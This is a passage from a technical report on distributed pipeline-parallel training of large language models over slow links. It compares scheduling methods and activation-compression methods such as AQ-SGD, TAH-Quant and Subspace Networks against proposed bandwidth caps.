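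The remedy is to keep more microbatches in progress. *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) points out that a microbatch in transit cannot take part in computation, so a pipeline needs at least one more microbatch than it has stages to overlap transfers with computation. When a transfer takes as long as a stage's two passes, the first group in the running example needs six more microbatches, one for each transfer, for a total of ten. These take up about 3.2 of the group's 3.5 free terabytes, or about 0.3 terabytes if it recomputes activations.

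Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, tested a scheduler of this kind on 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three regions, connected by 120 km of optical fibre. The scheduler runs as many extra forward passes as memory allows at the start of each step. Compared with 1F1B, it cut the share of time chips sat idle by up to 79 percent but made the average step only about 9 percent faster. Waiting therefore cannot have taken much more than a tenth of the time under 1F1B, so the test provides little evidence about how the scheduler would perform over slow links.

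Extra microbatches hide the transfers in the middle of a step but not those at its start and end. In the running example, the first microbatch makes three transfers before the last group can start, and the final gradients make three on the way back. If each transfer takes time t, the step lasts 41t instead of 35t, so a cap exactly equal to the required bandwidth makes the run 17 percent slower. Splitting the batch into 64 smaller microbatches halves the time per transfer and reduces the slowdown to 9 percent. This splitting has a limit, because latency does not shrink with the microbatch and chips compute less efficiently when they get too few tokens at a time.

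### Where to cut the model

These costs are another reason to use as few stages as memory allows. Each additional stage adds idle time and two more transfers that every microbatch must wait for.

The stages should also take equally long, since the slowest one limits the speed of the whole pipeline. In a standard transformer, the vectors have the same length after every layer, so traffic between stages is the same wherever the trainer splits the model, and only the balance of work matters. Adding one layer too many to a stage of 32 slows the entire run by about 3 percent. The last stage must also turn its final vectors into predictions over the whole vocabulary. Meta counted this output layer and the input table in the first stage as one layer each, as did Chen and colleagues. Groups with faster chips should get more layers.

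Tensor and expert parallelism stay inside the groups. Dai and colleagues, for example, used tensor parallelism only within servers of eight chips and sent only pipeline traffic between regions.

Sometimes it is better to leave chips out. Hoang and colleagues tested pools of two, four and six graphics processors (GPUs) on links of 100 Mbit/s to 2 Gbit/s, and their planner used one, three and five of them, respectively. Training steps took 36 to 61 percent less time than with a planner that had to use every GPU, though part of the gain came from dropping slow GPUs rather than slow links. In *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training*, Palak, Reddy and colleagues (2024) simulated adding a 60-GPU site to a 600-GPU site. Throughput did not improve, because sending activations between the sites made each step about 11 percent longer.

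Other planners look for the best route between regions. For example, *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) arranges pipelines to avoid slow links and use cheap electricity. Such planners exploit differences between links, but if an agreement put the same cap on every group, there would be no faster link to choose.

### Why group size drops out

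Suppose that a model is large enough to fill the memory of several groups. Each group has n chips, and each chip sustains f useful operations per second and has m bytes of memory. Training takes k bytes per parameter, 16 by the usual accounting. The group then performs F = nf operations per second and holds P = nm/k parameters. Putting both into the formula for boundary traffic, q·d·F/(6P), gives

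q · d · k · f / (6m) bytes per second.

The bandwidth needed between groups doesn't depend on the number of chips in each group. A larger group computes faster but also holds more layers, so it processes the same number of tokens per second. Two H100s can hold 10 billion parameters and process about 13,000 tokens per second, and sixty-four H100s can hold 320 billion parameters and process tokens at the same rate. The bandwidth depends on the model's width, the precision of the activations, the bytes per parameter and the chip's ratio of computing speed to memory.

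For H100s with 80 GB of memory running at 400 trillion operations per second, and a width of 16,384, the result is 0.44 GB/s, or 3.5 Gbit/s, in each direction at each boundary. A middle group has two boundaries, so it sends 7 Gbit/s in total. The running example needs three times as much because its stages fill only about a third of each group's memory. Lucid Computing's newer rack has about four times as much computing speed per byte of memory, which raises the 3.5 Gbit/s per boundary to about 15 Gbit/s.

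A pipeline needs the same bandwidth per group under either proposed cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's threshold of 1 to 10 Mbit/s is therefore about 100 to 1,000 times as strict as Lucid's cap of 1 Gbit/s, even though the two are fairly close per chip.

Small groups also make a pipeline longer. Llama would need 41 stages if each held 10 billion parameters. With 32 microbatches, those stages would be idle 56 percent of the time, and reducing the idle time to 10 percent would take 360 microbatches.

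The derivation treats a group as one large chip and ignores the overhead of dividing a stage among its chips. It assumes that chips sustain the same speed in groups of every size, that a stage can hold a fraction of a layer, and that every token uses every parameter once. It also leaves no memory for activations. Reserving a third of the memory for them raises the requirement by half, to 5.2 Gbit/s. Training at 8 bytes per parameter halves the original requirement to 1.7 Gbit/s, and recomputing activations reduces the original requirement by a quarter because the chips process fewer tokens per second.

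### SWARM

SWARM, the 2023 system behind the square-cube law, was an early attempt to run such a pipeline on cheap cloud machines that could disappear at any moment. Several machines serve each stage and register in a distributed directory. Small programs called trainers, which need no GPU, look up the machines for the next stage and send each microbatch to the one with the least accumulated processing time, so a machine that is twice as fast gets twice as many microbatches. If a machine doesn't answer, the trainer sends the microbatch to another in the same stage and avoids the first until it registers again.

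Machines can also change stages. Every five minutes they compare the queues at each stage, and a machine from the least busy stage moves to the busiest one and downloads that stage's current weights. In a simulation by Ryabinin and colleagues, based on a 32-hour record of machines joining and leaving, rebalancing kept throughput at 96 percent of the best possible, compared with 83 percent without it.

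The queues also reduce idle time, since a machine with several microbatches waiting can keep working while others are in transit. In a test with layers of GPT-3's width and 500 Mbit/s connections, Ryabinin and colleagues added about 100 milliseconds of latency. This increased the time per batch by 11 percent for SWARM and 32 percent for ordinary 1F1B.

The paper's largest run trained a 1-billion-parameter language model for about four weeks on 400 Nvidia T4s, a small data-centre GPU. Its learning curve was similar to that of an ordinary run on 128 A100s. The run sent activations and gradients over the links as 8-bit numbers. The abstract gives the network speed as less than 200 Mbit/s, but in the paper's load test, a T4 in the middle stage needed 318 Mbit/s for sending and 398 Mbit/s for receiving to stay fully busy, plus roughly 100 Mbit/s for other traffic.

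Sharing layers within the model also helped a great deal. The model had three stages, each of which applied one layer 16 times, so it required as much computation as a model with 13 billion parameters. Each machine therefore did 16 layers' worth of work for every vector it sent, while storing only one layer. With shared layers, the T4s reached 92 percent of the speed they would have had on a perfect network, and a set of A100s reached 66 percent. With ordinary layers, these figures fell to 46 and 32 percent.

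### Pipelines between data centres

Since 2024 the main motive for this research has changed. Companies now want to combine data centres because no single site can get enough power or chips. The links between these data centres are much faster than SWARM's, and most of the experiments send activations uncompressed.

| Test | Model | Links between sites | Speed compared with a single site |
|---|---|---|---|
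| Palak and colleagues, simulation of 3,000 GPUs at five sites | 60 layers | 5 Gbit/s per machine, at any distance | 94% per GPU |
| Chen and colleagues, simulation of 8,192 GPUs at two sites | Llama 3 405B | 512 Gbit/s, 4–128 ms | 77% |
| Chen and colleagues, 32 chips with artificial delays | 62 layers of Llama 3 70B size | Equivalent to 105 Gbit/s for 512 chips, 10–76 ms | 74–75% |
| Dai and colleagues, 64 chips in three regions | 13 and 72 billion parameters | Up to 3,200 Gbit/s in total, 120 km | No single-site run |

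In Chen and colleagues' 32-chip test, low bandwidth slowed the pipeline more than high latency did, even with a solver choosing the order of work and twice the memory for activations. Without delays, the best schedule took 0.108 seconds per microbatch. A latency of 76 milliseconds raised this to 0.115 seconds, while low bandwidth raised it to 0.144, although transfers occupied the link only about half of the time. Adding more boundaries slowed the pipeline further, and with four sites, low bandwidth and high latency, it ran at 65 percent of its undelayed speed.

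The simulation of Llama 3 405B also agrees with the traffic formula. Each site had 4,096 GPUs and half of the model, which by the formula requires about 55 GB/s. At 64 GB/s (512 Gbit/s), slightly above that requirement, the run was 1.3 times slower than on one site. These rates are far above the proposed caps, but no trainer under a cap would choose this layout. The model fills only about 1 percent of each site's memory, so the trainer would put complete replicas inside each site and use cross-site pipelines only for models that did not fit.

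Palak and colleagues also tested real hardware, using 12 A100s at three emulated sites, with 5 Gbit/s between machines and latencies of 10 to 40 milliseconds. The GPUs were busy about 45 percent of the time. The paper's headline result, training up to 17 times faster than with earlier systems, comes mostly from opening many network connections at once, because a single connection carried only 293 Mbit/s at 40 milliseconds. When the earlier systems also used many connections, the speedup was at most 1.8 times.

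That remaining gain came from letting replicas use each other's links. A machine with activations to send first spreads them across neighbouring machines over the fast local network, and all of them then transmit at once. This would help a trainer under an agreement that capped each link separately, but not under one that capped a group's total traffic. The simulation didn't cap a site's total traffic, so one site with 600 GPUs and 5 Gbit/s for each machine could in principle send 3,000 Gbit/s.

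The largest recent test on ordinary internet connections used a direct descendant of SWARM. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Volunteers contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, and the company Pluralis Research operated a few more. The model had seven stages, and a central service assigned each new machine to a stage short of capacity. After testing different connections, the organisers required contributors to have at least 200 Mbit/s of bandwidth and a round-trip latency of at most 80 milliseconds.

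The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of computing power, that was 63 percent of what a centralised H100 cluster achieved, and the final loss was close to that of a centralised reference run. Slow links probably do not explain all of the 37 percent shortfall, since the hardware was mixed and machines left the run 607 times. The pipeline worked at these speeds only because Avraham and colleagues cut the data crossing each boundary about 100-fold.

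## Sending activations with fewer bits

Halving the bits in each activation value halves the traffic at a pipeline boundary. The usual method is quantization, which rounds each value to one of a small set that needs fewer bits to represent. SWARM used 8-bit numbers, and later methods use about 4 bits.

### How quantization works

Four bits can distinguish 16 values. In the simplest scheme, the sender finds the smallest and largest numbers in a vector, spaces 16 levels evenly between them, and replaces each number with the index of the nearest level, from 0 to 15. The distance between adjacent levels is the *scale*. The receiver multiplies each index by the scale and adds the smallest value to approximate the original number.

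The six numbers in the table below range from −1.50 to 1.50. There are 15 gaps between 16 levels, so the scale is 3.0/15 = 0.2.

| Original | 0.62 | −1.50 | 0.17 | 1.50 | −0.48 | 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index sent (4 bits) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 12 |
| Restored | 0.7 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

Rounding moves a number by at most half the scale, which is 0.1 here. The error vector is about 5 percent as long as the original vector. The scale would be 0.43 with 3 bits and 1.0 with 2 bits.

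The sender also has to transmit the scale and the smallest value. As 16-bit numbers, they take 32 bits together, more than the 24 bits for the six indices. If 64 numbers share them, they add only half a bit per number.

A single large value, or outlier, can greatly increase the rounding error in the other values. If the 1.50 in the example were 28.5, the range would be 30 and the scale 2, so 0.62, 0.17, −0.48 and 0.94 would all be decoded as 0.5.

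Activations in language models contain such values. *OCGQuant* (2026) examines the inputs to layers in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. In most layers, the three largest values are far above the median, and large values tend to occupy the same few positions in the vector from token to token. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) reports values above 1,000 inside the feed-forward part of some layers, but no comparable outliers among the weights. A sender can confine an outlier's effect to one small block of the vector by giving each block its own scale. It can also spread the outlier over many positions before rounding, using a transform that the receiver can undo.

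### Why errors in activations do more harm

Training works fairly well with rounded weight gradients because independent rounding errors partly cancel when the replicas average their gradients. The sender can also round up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the rounded value equals the original on average.

Random rounding does not work as well for activations, because the later layers are nonlinear. Many networks contain a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose an activation is 0 and the sender transmits −1 or 1 with equal probability. The average is correct, but the function turns these values into 0 and 1, which average 0.5 instead of 0. The rest of the network then receives a value that is wrong on average, which biases the weight gradients too. More data does not remove this bias. Earlier convergence proofs had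 assumed there was no such bias, as Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Quantization with Guarantees*.

Errors also build up from one boundary to the next. In a pipeline of S stages, each training example passes through S − 1 roundings on the way forward and another S − 1 on the way back. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Clapping*, prove a bound on how fast a compressed pipeline learns. If each rounding has a relative error of at most ω, one term of the bound is multiplied by

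1 / (1 − ω)^(2(S − 1)).

With an error of 5 percent, this factor is 1.4 for four stages and about 60 for the 41 stages that Llama would need in groups of two H100s. The bound describes the worst case, and this term shrinks as training goes on, so a real run may suffer much less. But when Wang and colleagues rounded activations to 2 bits and their gradients to 4, a small language model learned fairly well with two stages but less well as they added more. Error build-up is therefore another reason to use few, large stages.

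Activation gradients usually need more bits than activations. In *Activations and Gradients Compression for Model-Parallel Training*, Rudakov, Beznosikov and colleagues (2024) trained a small image classifier split into four pipeline stages. Without compression, it classified 93.0 percent of test images correctly. With 4-bit activations, its accuracy was 92.9 percent with 8-bit gradients, 91.8 percent with 6-bit gradients and 82.7 percent with 4-bit gradients.

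They also found that a network adapts to the rounding. A classifier trained with 2-bit activations and 8-bit gradients scored 92 percent in testing with its activations still rounded, but 77 percent without rounding. A developer who trained a model this way might have to keep rounding activations when serving it, a minor inconvenience.

### An early comparison of methods

By 2023, engineers had many ways to compress weight gradients. In *Does Compressing Activations Help Model Parallel Training?*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same methods worked for activations. They used BERT-Large, a text model with 345 million parameters and 24 layers, and compressed the traffic of the last 12 layers, both between pipeline stages and within tensor-parallel layers.

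They compared quantization with two other methods, sparsification and autoencoders. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers and sets the rest to zero. Autoencoders are small learned networks that shorten each vector before sending and expand it afterwards. The table gives results for pre-training on 16 Nvidia V100 chips in four machines, with 10 Gbit/s between machines. The score is an average over GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after further training on each test.

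| Method | Time per training step | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1,422 ms | 82.9 |
| Autoencoder, 1,024 numbers shortened to 100 | 1,223 ms | 83.0 |
| Sparsification, largest values only | 1,353 ms | 51.6 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 2,595 ms | 83.1 |

Sparsification ruined the model's quality, while quantization preserved it but almost doubled training time. Much of that slowdown came from the software. Encoding and decoding took time, and PyTorch could not handle gradients for integer data, so the activation gradients were sent at full size.

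The result has little bearing on training under a cap, where sending takes far longer than encoding. In the running example, a 1 GB microbatch takes about 8 seconds to cross a 1 Gbit/s link, so even a slow encoder would save time. A finding that has held up better is that compressing the first few layers hurt accuracy much more than compressing the last few. Bian and colleagues attribute this to early errors accumulating as they pass through the later layers.

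### AQ-SGD: sending only what has changed

Wang and colleagues designed their method, AQ-SGD, for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small dataset. Fine-tuning often goes through the same data several times, and an example's activations change little from one pass to the next.

The first time an example is processed, the sending stage transmits its activations a without compression, and both stages store a copy, m. The next time, the activations are different because the weights have changed. The sender computes the difference a − m, rounds it to a few bits and sends it. Both stages add the rounded difference to their stored copy, and the receiving stage uses the updated copy as its input. The receiving stage sends activation gradients back with ordinary rounding, usually to between 4 and 8 bits.

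Rounding differences causes less error because they cover a smaller range. If no number in the six-number example moved by more than 0.15 between passes, the 16 levels would cover a range of only 0.3, and the scale would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. Errors from earlier passes don't accumulate, because each new difference is measured from the stored copy and corrects the errors in it. As training converges, the weights change less, so the differences shrink and the rounding becomes more accurate.

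Wang and colleagues prove that after T updates the average squared length of the gradient is at most a constant divided by √T, the same rate as training without compression. The proof requires the rounding error to stay below about 71 percent of the length of the vector being rounded, but does not assume the resulting weight gradients are correct on average.

This guarantee is weakened by its constant, which grows with the number of training examples, N. If training processes one example at a time and makes E passes, then T = NE, and N/√T equals √(N/E). This is small only if there are far more passes than examples, and no practical run comes close to that. Kong and colleagues add that the proof for more than two stages assumes that errors do not accumulate across boundaries. The case for AQ-SGD therefore depends on its experiments.

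Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on eight machines with one V100 each. With AQ-SGD using 3 or 4 bits for activations and 6 or 8 for gradients, the loss fell almost as fast per step as with 32-bit numbers, while direct rounding produced a worse model or failed. When they reduced the network speed from 10 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s, uncompressed training slowed from 3.8 sequences per second to 0.5, while AQ-SGD slowed only from 4.0 to between 3.0 and 3.4. Across their tests, AQ-SGD reached the same loss up to 4.3 times faster than uncompressed training. That baseline used 32-bit numbers, so the advantage over today's usual 16 bits would be smaller.

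AQ-SGD has to store earlier activations, which Wang and colleagues estimate take up about 1 terabyte for the GPT-2 runs. They kept these on solid-state drives, and loading them took 12 milliseconds, well within the 44 milliseconds of a forward pass. For pre-training on the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the stored activations would take up about 510 petabytes on each side of each boundary at 16 bits per number. Storing them with fewer bits would help, but the main problem is that a model in pre-training sees most of its data only once, so AQ-SGD would usually have no earlier copy to compare with and would send nearly everything uncompressed.

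Kong and colleagues avoid this by using the same batch for several steps in a row. Each stage then has to store only the current batch's activations and gradients, which takes gigabytes instead of terabytes. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model over links capped at 100 MB/s, slightly below Lucid Computing's proposed 125 MB/s. Their method followed the uncompressed loss curve step for step, while direct compression, which combined sparsification with quantization, failed to converge. However, their method trains on less varied data. In one of their recommended settings, each step has a 40 percent chance of drawing a new batch, so a batch stays in use for 2.5 steps on average and a run of a given length sees only 40 percent as much distinct text. A 1-billion-parameter test does not show how much this would hurt a frontier model's performance.

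### TAH-Quant: rounding without a stored copy

*TAH-QUANT* (2025) returns to rounding the activations themselves but handles outliers more carefully. It needs no earlier copy of the activations, so it works on data used only once in training.

The sender divides each token's vector into tiles of 64 consecutive numbers. Each tile has its own scale and minimum value, so an outlier can reduce the precision of at most 63 other numbers. At Llama's width of 16,384, a vector has 256 tiles.

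The sender then decides how many bits each tile gets. It uses entropy to measure how evenly the tile's total magnitude is spread over its 64 numbers. Entropy is highest when all 64 have the same magnitude. The most even 80 percent of tiles get 4 bits per number and the rest get 3. Tiles with outliers get fewer bits because the next step helps them most.

If the largest number in a tile is more than twice the second largest, the sender applies a Hadamard transform. For four numbers, this means adding them up four times with different patterns of plus and minus signs, and halving each sum. The numbers 12, 1, −1 and 0 become 6, 5, 7 and 6. Their range shrinks from 13 to 2, and the scale shrinks with it. The receiver applies the same transform to get the original numbers back, apart from the rounding error.

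The position of the outlier matters because only the first number has a plus sign in every sum. If the 12 were in second place, the results would be 6, −6, 7 and −5, and the range would still be 13. TAH-Quant therefore swaps the largest number into first place before the transform. In a short test, the training loss after 500 steps was 2.55 with this rule, 2.60 when the sender transformed every tile, and 2.63 when it transformed none.

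TAH-Quant sends about 4.41 bits per activation, including the scales and other bookkeeping, for a compression ratio of 3.6. The extra computation added about 1 percent to the step time in a four-stage pipeline.

The speed tests used GPT-2 on eight consumer GPUs, one per stage. The two compressed methods used 4-bit activations. The table gives tokens per second.

| Link speed | 32-bit numbers | AQ-SGD, 8-bit gradients | TAH-Quant, 6-bit gradients |
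|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2,600 | 4,749 | 5,650 |
| 500 Mbit/s | 2,482 | 4,311 | 5,749 |
| 100 Mbit/s | 751 | 3,310 | 4,045 |

TAH-Quant was up to a third faster than AQ-SGD, probably because its gradients are smaller and it doesn't have to move stored activations in and out of memory.

Pre-training is the more important test for a cap. *TAH-QUANT* compares two runs of a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained from scratch in four stages on 6 billion tokens. The final perplexity on unseen text (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) was 20.64 with compression and 20.67 with 16-bit numbers. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 billion tokens, the perplexities stayed within 0.013 of each other. Both runs were short, since a model of that size would normally be trained on hundreds of times as many tokens.

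Compressing gradients again caused problems. These experiments normally sent activation gradients with plain rounding, and in one long pre-training run the loss became undefined at around 1.9 billion tokens, even with 8-bit gradients. Restarting from a saved copy with 10-bit gradients fixed the problem. In a separate 600-step test, the loss climbed from 2.87 to 6.04 with plain 4-bit gradients but fell to 2.52 when the 4-bit gradients used TAH-Quant's tiles and transform. Using 4 bits in both directions therefore seems feasible, but it was tested in a much shorter run than 4-bit activations alone.

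Using fewer bits did not work. With 2 bits in 80 percent of the tiles and 3 in the rest, the loss fell only from 3.31 to 3.15 in 600 steps. Even going from 4 bits to 3 raised the loss at step 600 from 2.49 to 2.58.

### Results from 2026

In the newest test of 4-bit traffic, *FP4Quant* (November 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, for 10,000 steps on mathematical text. They used NVFP4, a 4-bit number format from Nvidia whose levels lie closer together near zero, and applied a Hadamard transform to every block of 64 numbers.

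When they compressed only the traffic between pipeline stages, the loss was 2.1525 with their method, compared with 2.1505 for 16-bit numbers and 2.1653 for TAH-Quant. By the scaling law used earlier to convert loss into computation, matching the 16-bit loss would take roughly 2 percent more computation with their method and 15 percent more with TAH-Quant. The conversion is rough because the law describes training from scratch, and Qwen-7B almost certainly started from trained weights, since it answered 54 percent of the questions in a Chinese multiple-choice exam after 10,000 steps of mathematics. The comparison also comes from the developers of the method that beat TAH-Quant, and the earlier pre-training runs had found no loss gap for TAH-Quant.

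The same experiments show how errors build up. When Liu and colleagues applied their method to tensor parallelism, where exchanges are much more frequent, the loss rose to 2.2306, and with TAH-Quant it rose to 3.4848. At pipeline boundaries, blocks of 256 numbers still gave a loss of 2.1626, but blocks of 512 gave 3.4270. Compression made the pipeline only about 1 percent faster, as expected on eight H100s in a single machine, where the links were not the bottleneck.

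A related technique, which uses 4-bit numbers for the matrix multiplications themselves, has been tested in much longer runs. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens, with a loss close to that of an 8-bit run. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues trained two models on 1 trillion tokens each, with final losses less than 0.81 and 1.2 percent above those of 16-bit training. By the same scaling law, closing gaps of that size would take 18 and 28 percent more computation.

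These runs round activations in most layers, while a four-stage pipeline rounds them at only three boundaries, so 4-bit traffic looks plausible at scale. However, in 4-bit arithmetic the chip rounds the inputs to each multiplication and usually keeps a more precise copy of the vector that passes from layer to layer. At a pipeline boundary, the next stage receives only the rounded vector.

The long runs also show that short tests can be misleading. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4-bit arithmetic in every layer of a model with 8 billion parameters, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. Keeping the last 15 percent of the layers at 16 bits prevented this. The ranking of different 4-bit methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and some of the weaker ones looked better at first. TAH-Quant's longest pre-training comparison stopped at 6 billion tokens.

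### The running example at 1 Gbit/s

The running example needs 11 Gbit/s per boundary with 16-bit numbers, so a cap of 1 Gbit/s each way on every link limits it to about 9 percent of its uncapped speed. Sending every number with 4 bits reduces the requirement to about 2.8 Gbit/s and raises the speed to 36 percent. A cap on each group's total traffic lowers these speeds, because a middle group sends two streams.

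| Bits per activation | Bits per activation gradient | Speed, 1 Gbit/s each way on each link | Speed, 1 Gbit/s each way per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 8 | 18% | 9% |
| 4 | 8 | 18% | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 36% | 18% |
| 4.41 | 4.41 | 33% | 16% |

Under a cap on each link, 4-bit activations bring no benefit as long as the gradients have 8 bits, because the two streams travel in opposite directions and the larger one limits the speed. The last row includes TAH-Quant's bookkeeping. All the figures leave out the waits at the start and end of each step, which would lower them slightly, and any extra tokens the run needs because of rounding errors. If those tokens add 2 to 15 percent more computation, the 36 percent recovery falls to 31 to 35 percent.

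A trainer could improve on this by also splitting the model into two stages instead of four. Sending activations in 4 bits would then reduce the required bandwidth from 5.5 to 1.4 Gbit/s each way, and the pipeline would run at 72 percent of its uncapped speed even under a cap on total traffic. This would not work for models too large to fit on two groups of chips.

To run the four-stage layout at full speed under the same cap, the groups would have to send each number in about 0.7 bits. Rounding each number separately takes at least one bit, and training with TAH-Quant was already unstable at two bits.

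## Sending activations in fewer dimensions

Rounding leaves at least one bit per number, so it can compress 16-bit traffic at most 16-fold. To go further, the sender has to transmit fewer numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8,192 bytes at 16 bits each. If 41 numbers are enough to describe it, the sender can transmit those in 82 bytes, about a hundredth of the original size, without any rounding.

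### Projecting a vector and restoring it

The usual method uses a matrix U with d rows and k columns. The sender multiplies the activation vector x by U and transmits the k results, z = xU. The receiver multiplies z by the transpose of U (U with its rows and columns swapped) to get x̂ = zUᵀ, which again has d entries. The columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the k results are the vector's coordinates along k directions. The vectors that can be built from those directions form a k-dimensional *subspace*.

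For example, with d = 4 and k = 2, the columns could be (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). The vector (3, 3, 1, 1) then has the coordinates 4 and 2. The receiver adds 4 times the first column to 2 times the second and recovers (3, 3, 1, 1) exactly. The vector (4, 2, 1, 1) has the same coordinates, so the receiver also restores it as (3, 3, 1, 1). The projection discards the part of this second vector that lies outside the subspace.

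With d = 4,096 and k = 41, projecting with a random U keeps on average only 1 percent of the squared length of a vector pointing in a random direction. Projection therefore works only if the activations lie in or near a small subspace, or if training can push them into one. Researchers disagree about whether training can do this without making the model worse.

### From dropped columns to Subspace Networks

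The Pluralis Research group that first reported 100-fold compression began with a simpler method. In the workshop paper *Beyond Top-K*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) dropped the same positions from every vector in a sequence, choosing those with the smallest values overall. A small model with a width of 512 learned as well with 90 percent of the positions dropped as it did without compression. Ordinary sparsification, which keeps the largest individual values, made training diverge when it removed only 10 percent of the values in both directions.

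Tenfold compression is still below the ideal limit of rounding. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) increased compression from 90 to 99 percent by changing the model itself. They wanted a method that adds no error at the boundaries, because they had proved that errors can grow exponentially with depth if each layer amplifies the errors it receives.

The method relies on the way a transformer builds up its vectors. A layer doesn't replace the vector it receives but adds two results to it, one from attention and one from the feed-forward part. At any boundary, the vector is therefore the token's starting vector e, called its *embedding*, plus everything that the layers so far have added:

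x = e + Σ (aᵢAᵢ + hᵢBᵢ).

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the output matrices of the two parts of layer i, and aᵢ and hᵢ are the intermediate vectors multiplied by them. (Some models also add a vector for the token's position, which every stage can compute for itself.) A vector times a matrix is a weighted sum of the matrix's rows, so if the rows of all the output matrices lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, everything the layers add does too.

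Ramasinghe and colleagues choose a random subspace with k = 40 and start the output matrices inside it. Ordinary Adam would soon move them out, because it divides the change to each weight by a different number, which changes the rows' directions. Their modified version of Adam uses one divisor for a whole row, which changes the row's length but not its direction. This keeps the feed-forward matrices in the subspace. The attention matrices still drift out, so the method projects them back at every step, which adds about 1 percent to the time of a forward pass.

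The method also adjusts the subspace every 500 steps. It finds which parts of the gradients fall outside the subspace, tilts the subspace slightly towards them and sends the new U to all stages.

Forcing embeddings into the subspace made the model worse, so the method splits each one into a fixed part, which can point in any direction, and a trainable part inside the subspace. Every stage stores a table of the fixed parts, which takes about 400 MB in the 2-billion-parameter test model. The sender subtracts the token's fixed part from the activation before projecting it. The receiver looks up the fixed part by the token's identity and adds it back.

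For each token, the sender transmits 40 numbers forward, and the receiving stage also needs the token's identity, which takes a few bytes. In the backward pass, the receiving stage sends the activation gradient back as 40 numbers. The projection discards the rest of the gradient, but that part could only have moved the earlier output matrices out of the subspace, which the method doesn't allow.

### What "lossless" leaves out

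Ramasinghe and colleagues call this compression lossless, and it is in the sense that the next stage receives exactly the vector that the previous one computed. Any harm to performance would come from the constraint on the model. In a standard layer with 12d² parameters, the two output matrices hold 5d². At 100-fold compression they keep about 1 percent of their degrees of freedom, so roughly 41 percent of the layer's parameters can no longer vary independently. The information that the layers add about a token's context must also fit into 40 numbers. This limit applies even between layers within a group, where bandwidth is not capped, because every earlier layer contributes to the vector at the boundary.

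This is said to do little harm because ordinary training already leads to something similar. In an uncompressed model with 2 billion parameters, the "stable rank" of the output matrices fell sharply during training, and it is also very low in published Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Phi models. Stable rank measures how many directions a matrix uses, but it depends heavily on the strongest one. A matrix with one direction of strength 10 and a hundred of strength 1 has a stable rank of only 2, although the hundred weaker directions hold half of its total squared strength. A low stable rank therefore doesn't show that a model can do without the other directions. The paper's convergence proof doesn't show this either, because it establishes that constrained training converges but not that it reaches an equally good loss.

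The evidence for the method therefore has to come from experiments, most of which used a model with 2 billion parameters, eight layers and a width of 4,096. Each layer ran on its own A10G, a modest data-centre GPU, and simulated links between the GPUs averaged 80 Mbit/s. After 12 hours of training on Wikipedia articles, the compressed model had a perplexity of 23.01, compared with 23.08 for an uncompressed model with 100 Gbit/s links. Without compression, the slow links reduced the speed from 603 tokens per second to 36.

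These comparisons are per hour of training, but comparing per token would give almost the same result, because the compressed run was only 2 percent slower than the one on the fast network. The short runs are a bigger problem. At 600 tokens per second, 12 hours of training covers 26 million tokens, or about 200 million if the reported speed is for each GPU. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 40 billion tokens for this model.

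A smaller model, with 640 million parameters, got a full training run on 12 billion tokens. After the same number of steps, its perplexity on web text was 12.53 with compression and 12.61 without. This is the paper's best evidence that compression did not slow learning per token. But the paper doesn't give this model's width, so its compression ratio may have been lower than 100.

The largest test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 GPUs in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia. The links between stages ran at 60 to 350 Mbit/s. The compressed run's loss fell as fast per hour as that of an uncompressed run within a single region, where links had at least 16 Gbit/s. An uncompressed run on the slow links was 13 times slower.

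### ResBM

Two other teams have since built their own versions of Subspace Networks to compare with their new methods, and both found that their own method did better. One team, from Macrocosmos AI, a company that trains models over the internet, compared Subspace Networks with its own design, *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo and colleagues, 2026). On a 2-billion-parameter model, at 100-fold and 128-fold compression, ResBM reached a lower loss with each of the two optimizers they tried. No official code for Subspace Networks was available, so the team built a rival's method from its description, and their version may not have been as good as the original.

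ResBM compresses activations at each boundary between stages and leaves the weights in the rest of the model unconstrained. A small network at the end of one stage, the encoder, reduces the feed-forward output to 32 numbers. Another at the start of the next stage, the decoder, expands them back to 4,096. These networks train with the rest of the model and add 3.3 percent to its parameters.

Earlier autoencoders worked in a similar way, but ResBM also keeps a direct path around the encoder and decoder. Transformers are easier to train because each layer adds to its input, which gives gradients a path back around the layer. ResBM keeps a narrow version of this path by adding the first 32 entries of the incoming vector to the encoder's output. After the boundary, it fills the remaining 4,064 positions with zeros and adds the result to the output of the next attention step. These 32 positions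 run the length of the model without passing through a learned transformation.

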